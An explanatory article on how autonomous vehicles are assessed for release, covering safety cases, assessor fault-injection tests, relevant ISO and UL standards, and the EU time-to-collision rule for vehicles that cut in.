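Manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible test tools and continuous monitoring after release. WAM reports that they must validate the system through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and that it must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the January draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rules rely on a safety case rather than a single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by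 evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

An authority can check that argument with its own tests. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor can start from the claims in the safety case and choose tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. These tests may be virtual if the simulator can handle the scenario. Claims about faults would be good candidates for testing. If a manufacturer claims that the car stops safely when its camera freezes, an assessor could freeze the camera on a bend that the manufacturer never tested.

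How test results can be used to decide on release will depend largely on what evidence authorities accept. The draft guidance on this point, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026), was due to return to the working party in September 2026.

### Technical standards

Several technical standards cover parts of this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and includes fault injection among its recommended test methods. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a fault-free network missing a pedestrian in low sun. The EU regulation makes the same distinction between functional and operational safety. It requires assessors to be competent in both standards and able to relate them to ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity.

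Testers can sort a campaign's results by cause, because different causes need different remedies. A flipped bit or a frozen camera falls under ISO 26262, rain on a working lens under ISO 21448, and a manipulated camera signal under cybersecurity. A second camera may compensate for a frozen one, but it helps little in rain if both cameras feed a network that misreads rain.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements these standards with guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data and training behind a network. UL 4600 is a standard for assessing the safety case of an autonomous product. It sets out what the safety case should cover but doesn't set a score that the vehicle must reach, so a campaign can provide some of the evidence but can't establish compliance by itself.

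### Fixed pass marks or a reasoned argument

A fixed pass mark leaves little room for negotiation. For vehicles that cut in, the EU regulation sets a threshold for the time to collision, the time until impact if neither car changes its speed. The values in the regulation follow from

T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, T is 1.18 seconds. If more time remains when the other car enters the lane, the automated car must avoid the collision, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

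Anyone with the recording can check this rule, and it applies equally to every manufacturer. It can also be used to measure the effect of a fault. If late commands add 0.6 seconds to the braking delay, the time the agent needs at the same closing speed rises from 1.18 to 1.78 seconds. If it can only brake, it will hit vehicles that cut in with between 1.18 and 1.78 seconds left, all of which it should have avoided.

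Pass marks cover only the situations their writers anticipated. The EU rule on avoiding pedestrians who step into the road in plain view applies to people crossing at up to 5 km/h, and a running child is faster. Above that speed, the manufacturer may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity, but only if it can show that this makes people safer. Developers can also tune an agent to fixed tests, as happened with CARLA's older driving score.

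A safety case can cover situations that no list contains, and it can suit the vehicle. A shuttle on a fixed route at 20 km/h needs different evidence from a robotaxi in a large city. The manufacturer must also explain why the tester chose these faults, how often they occur and why the simulator is trustworthy, none of which appears in a pass rate. The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it, selects the evidence and may know far more about the system than the assessor. A long, well-written argument can make a poor result look like a minor exception.

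The EU regulation already combines the two approaches, with numerical limits for listed scenarios and a reasoned demonstration for untested conditions. A manufacturer can do the same with a campaign by writing the campaign's limits into the claims of its safety case. For example, an assessor can use new injections to test the claim that a half-second camera freeze adds no more than 1 percentage point to the crash rate at junctions, whereas "the agent tolerates brief camera faults" is too vague for any result to contradict. If the upper end of the interval for the increase in crash rate is above 1 point, the manufacturer has to fix the agent or withdraw the claim, along with every conclusion in the safety case that depends on it.
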